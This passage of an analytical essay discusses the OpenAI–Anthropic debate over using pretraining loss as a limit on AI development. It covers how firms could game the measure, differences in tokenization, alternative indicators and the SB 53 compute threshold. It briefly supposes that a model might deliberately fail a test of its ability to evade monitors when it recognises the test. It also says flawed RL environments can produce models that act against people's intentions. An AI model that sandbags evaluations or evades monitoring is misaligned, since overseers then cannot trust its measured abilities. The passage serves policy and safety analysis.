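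Kaplan also argues that companies could easily get around a limit on loss. He says a company could adjust its training, at almost no cost, so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply. Most people who game an indicator want to look better than they are, but a company under this limit would want to look worse, which is usually easier.

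Davidmanheim is less worried, and thinks perplexity is harder to game than most plausible alternatives unless a company deliberately sabotages its results on a known set of texts. Outside auditors could make such sabotage harder by testing models on secret texts. They couldn't easily detect it by looking for models that are surprisingly capable for their loss, because honest reinforcement learning also produces such models.

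Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. The prediction is plausible, since GPT-4o and o3 show how much a company can improve a model without reducing the model's loss. But OpenAI made those improvements when no limit existed, so they show only that companies can improve models this way. Nobody knows how many companies would do so because of a limit.

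Companies would also have trouble applying a common limit fairly. Models split text into tokens in different ways, and Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 900. If one splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.72, and the second looks much closer to the range that Pachocki flagged. OpenAI employees replied that this is not hard to adjust for, which is true if everyone uses the same text and divides by its length in characters. For now, each company measures loss on its own data, so outsiders can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights.

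As alternatives, Kaplan suggests tracking a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Lorica (2026) similarly argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that AI's share of the research and people's ability to monitor it deserve at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance.

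These indicators are closer to the dangers that both companies describe, but they share the weaknesses of other safety tests. A capability index depends on benchmarks someone has already thought of, and a model might deliberately fail a test of its ability to evade monitors if it recognises the test. Loss is cruder, but it is available earlier and doesn't depend on guessing which abilities will matter. It therefore makes sense to track loss alongside these indicators.

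### What the dispute has changed

OpenAI's figures influenced what Anthropic disclosed. Kaplan writes that he is "responding in kind" by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, a kind of data companies rarely share. Mowshowitz had called on Anthropic to publish it four days earlier, so public pressure may also have helped. The essay also set an agenda, since within two weeks METR had analysed the trend and another leading company had proposed a rival set of indicators.

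There is less evidence that the reports changed decisions. Faisal reports that in late November, shortly after OpenAI's essay came out, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks. But Anthropic said it did so out of concern about AI improving itself, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already called for companies to slow down. The delay would be evidence of perplexity's influence only if Anthropic had tied it to a level of loss.

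The episode also suggests limits to the summary reports' influence. When the two companies discussed how to restrain their most capable models, neither took its main measure from any of the six main reports. OpenAI chose a number it already tracked internally, and Anthropic compared models on its own version of an index from Epoch, a research group. Companies may prefer indicators they can measure during development, and an annual or half-yearly report can't provide those.

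The choice of indicator matters more once it is written into law, because a law is harder to revise than an index. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to 凤凰网科技, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier. Unless California updates the threshold, some of the models its lawmakers were most concerned about may not count as frontier models.
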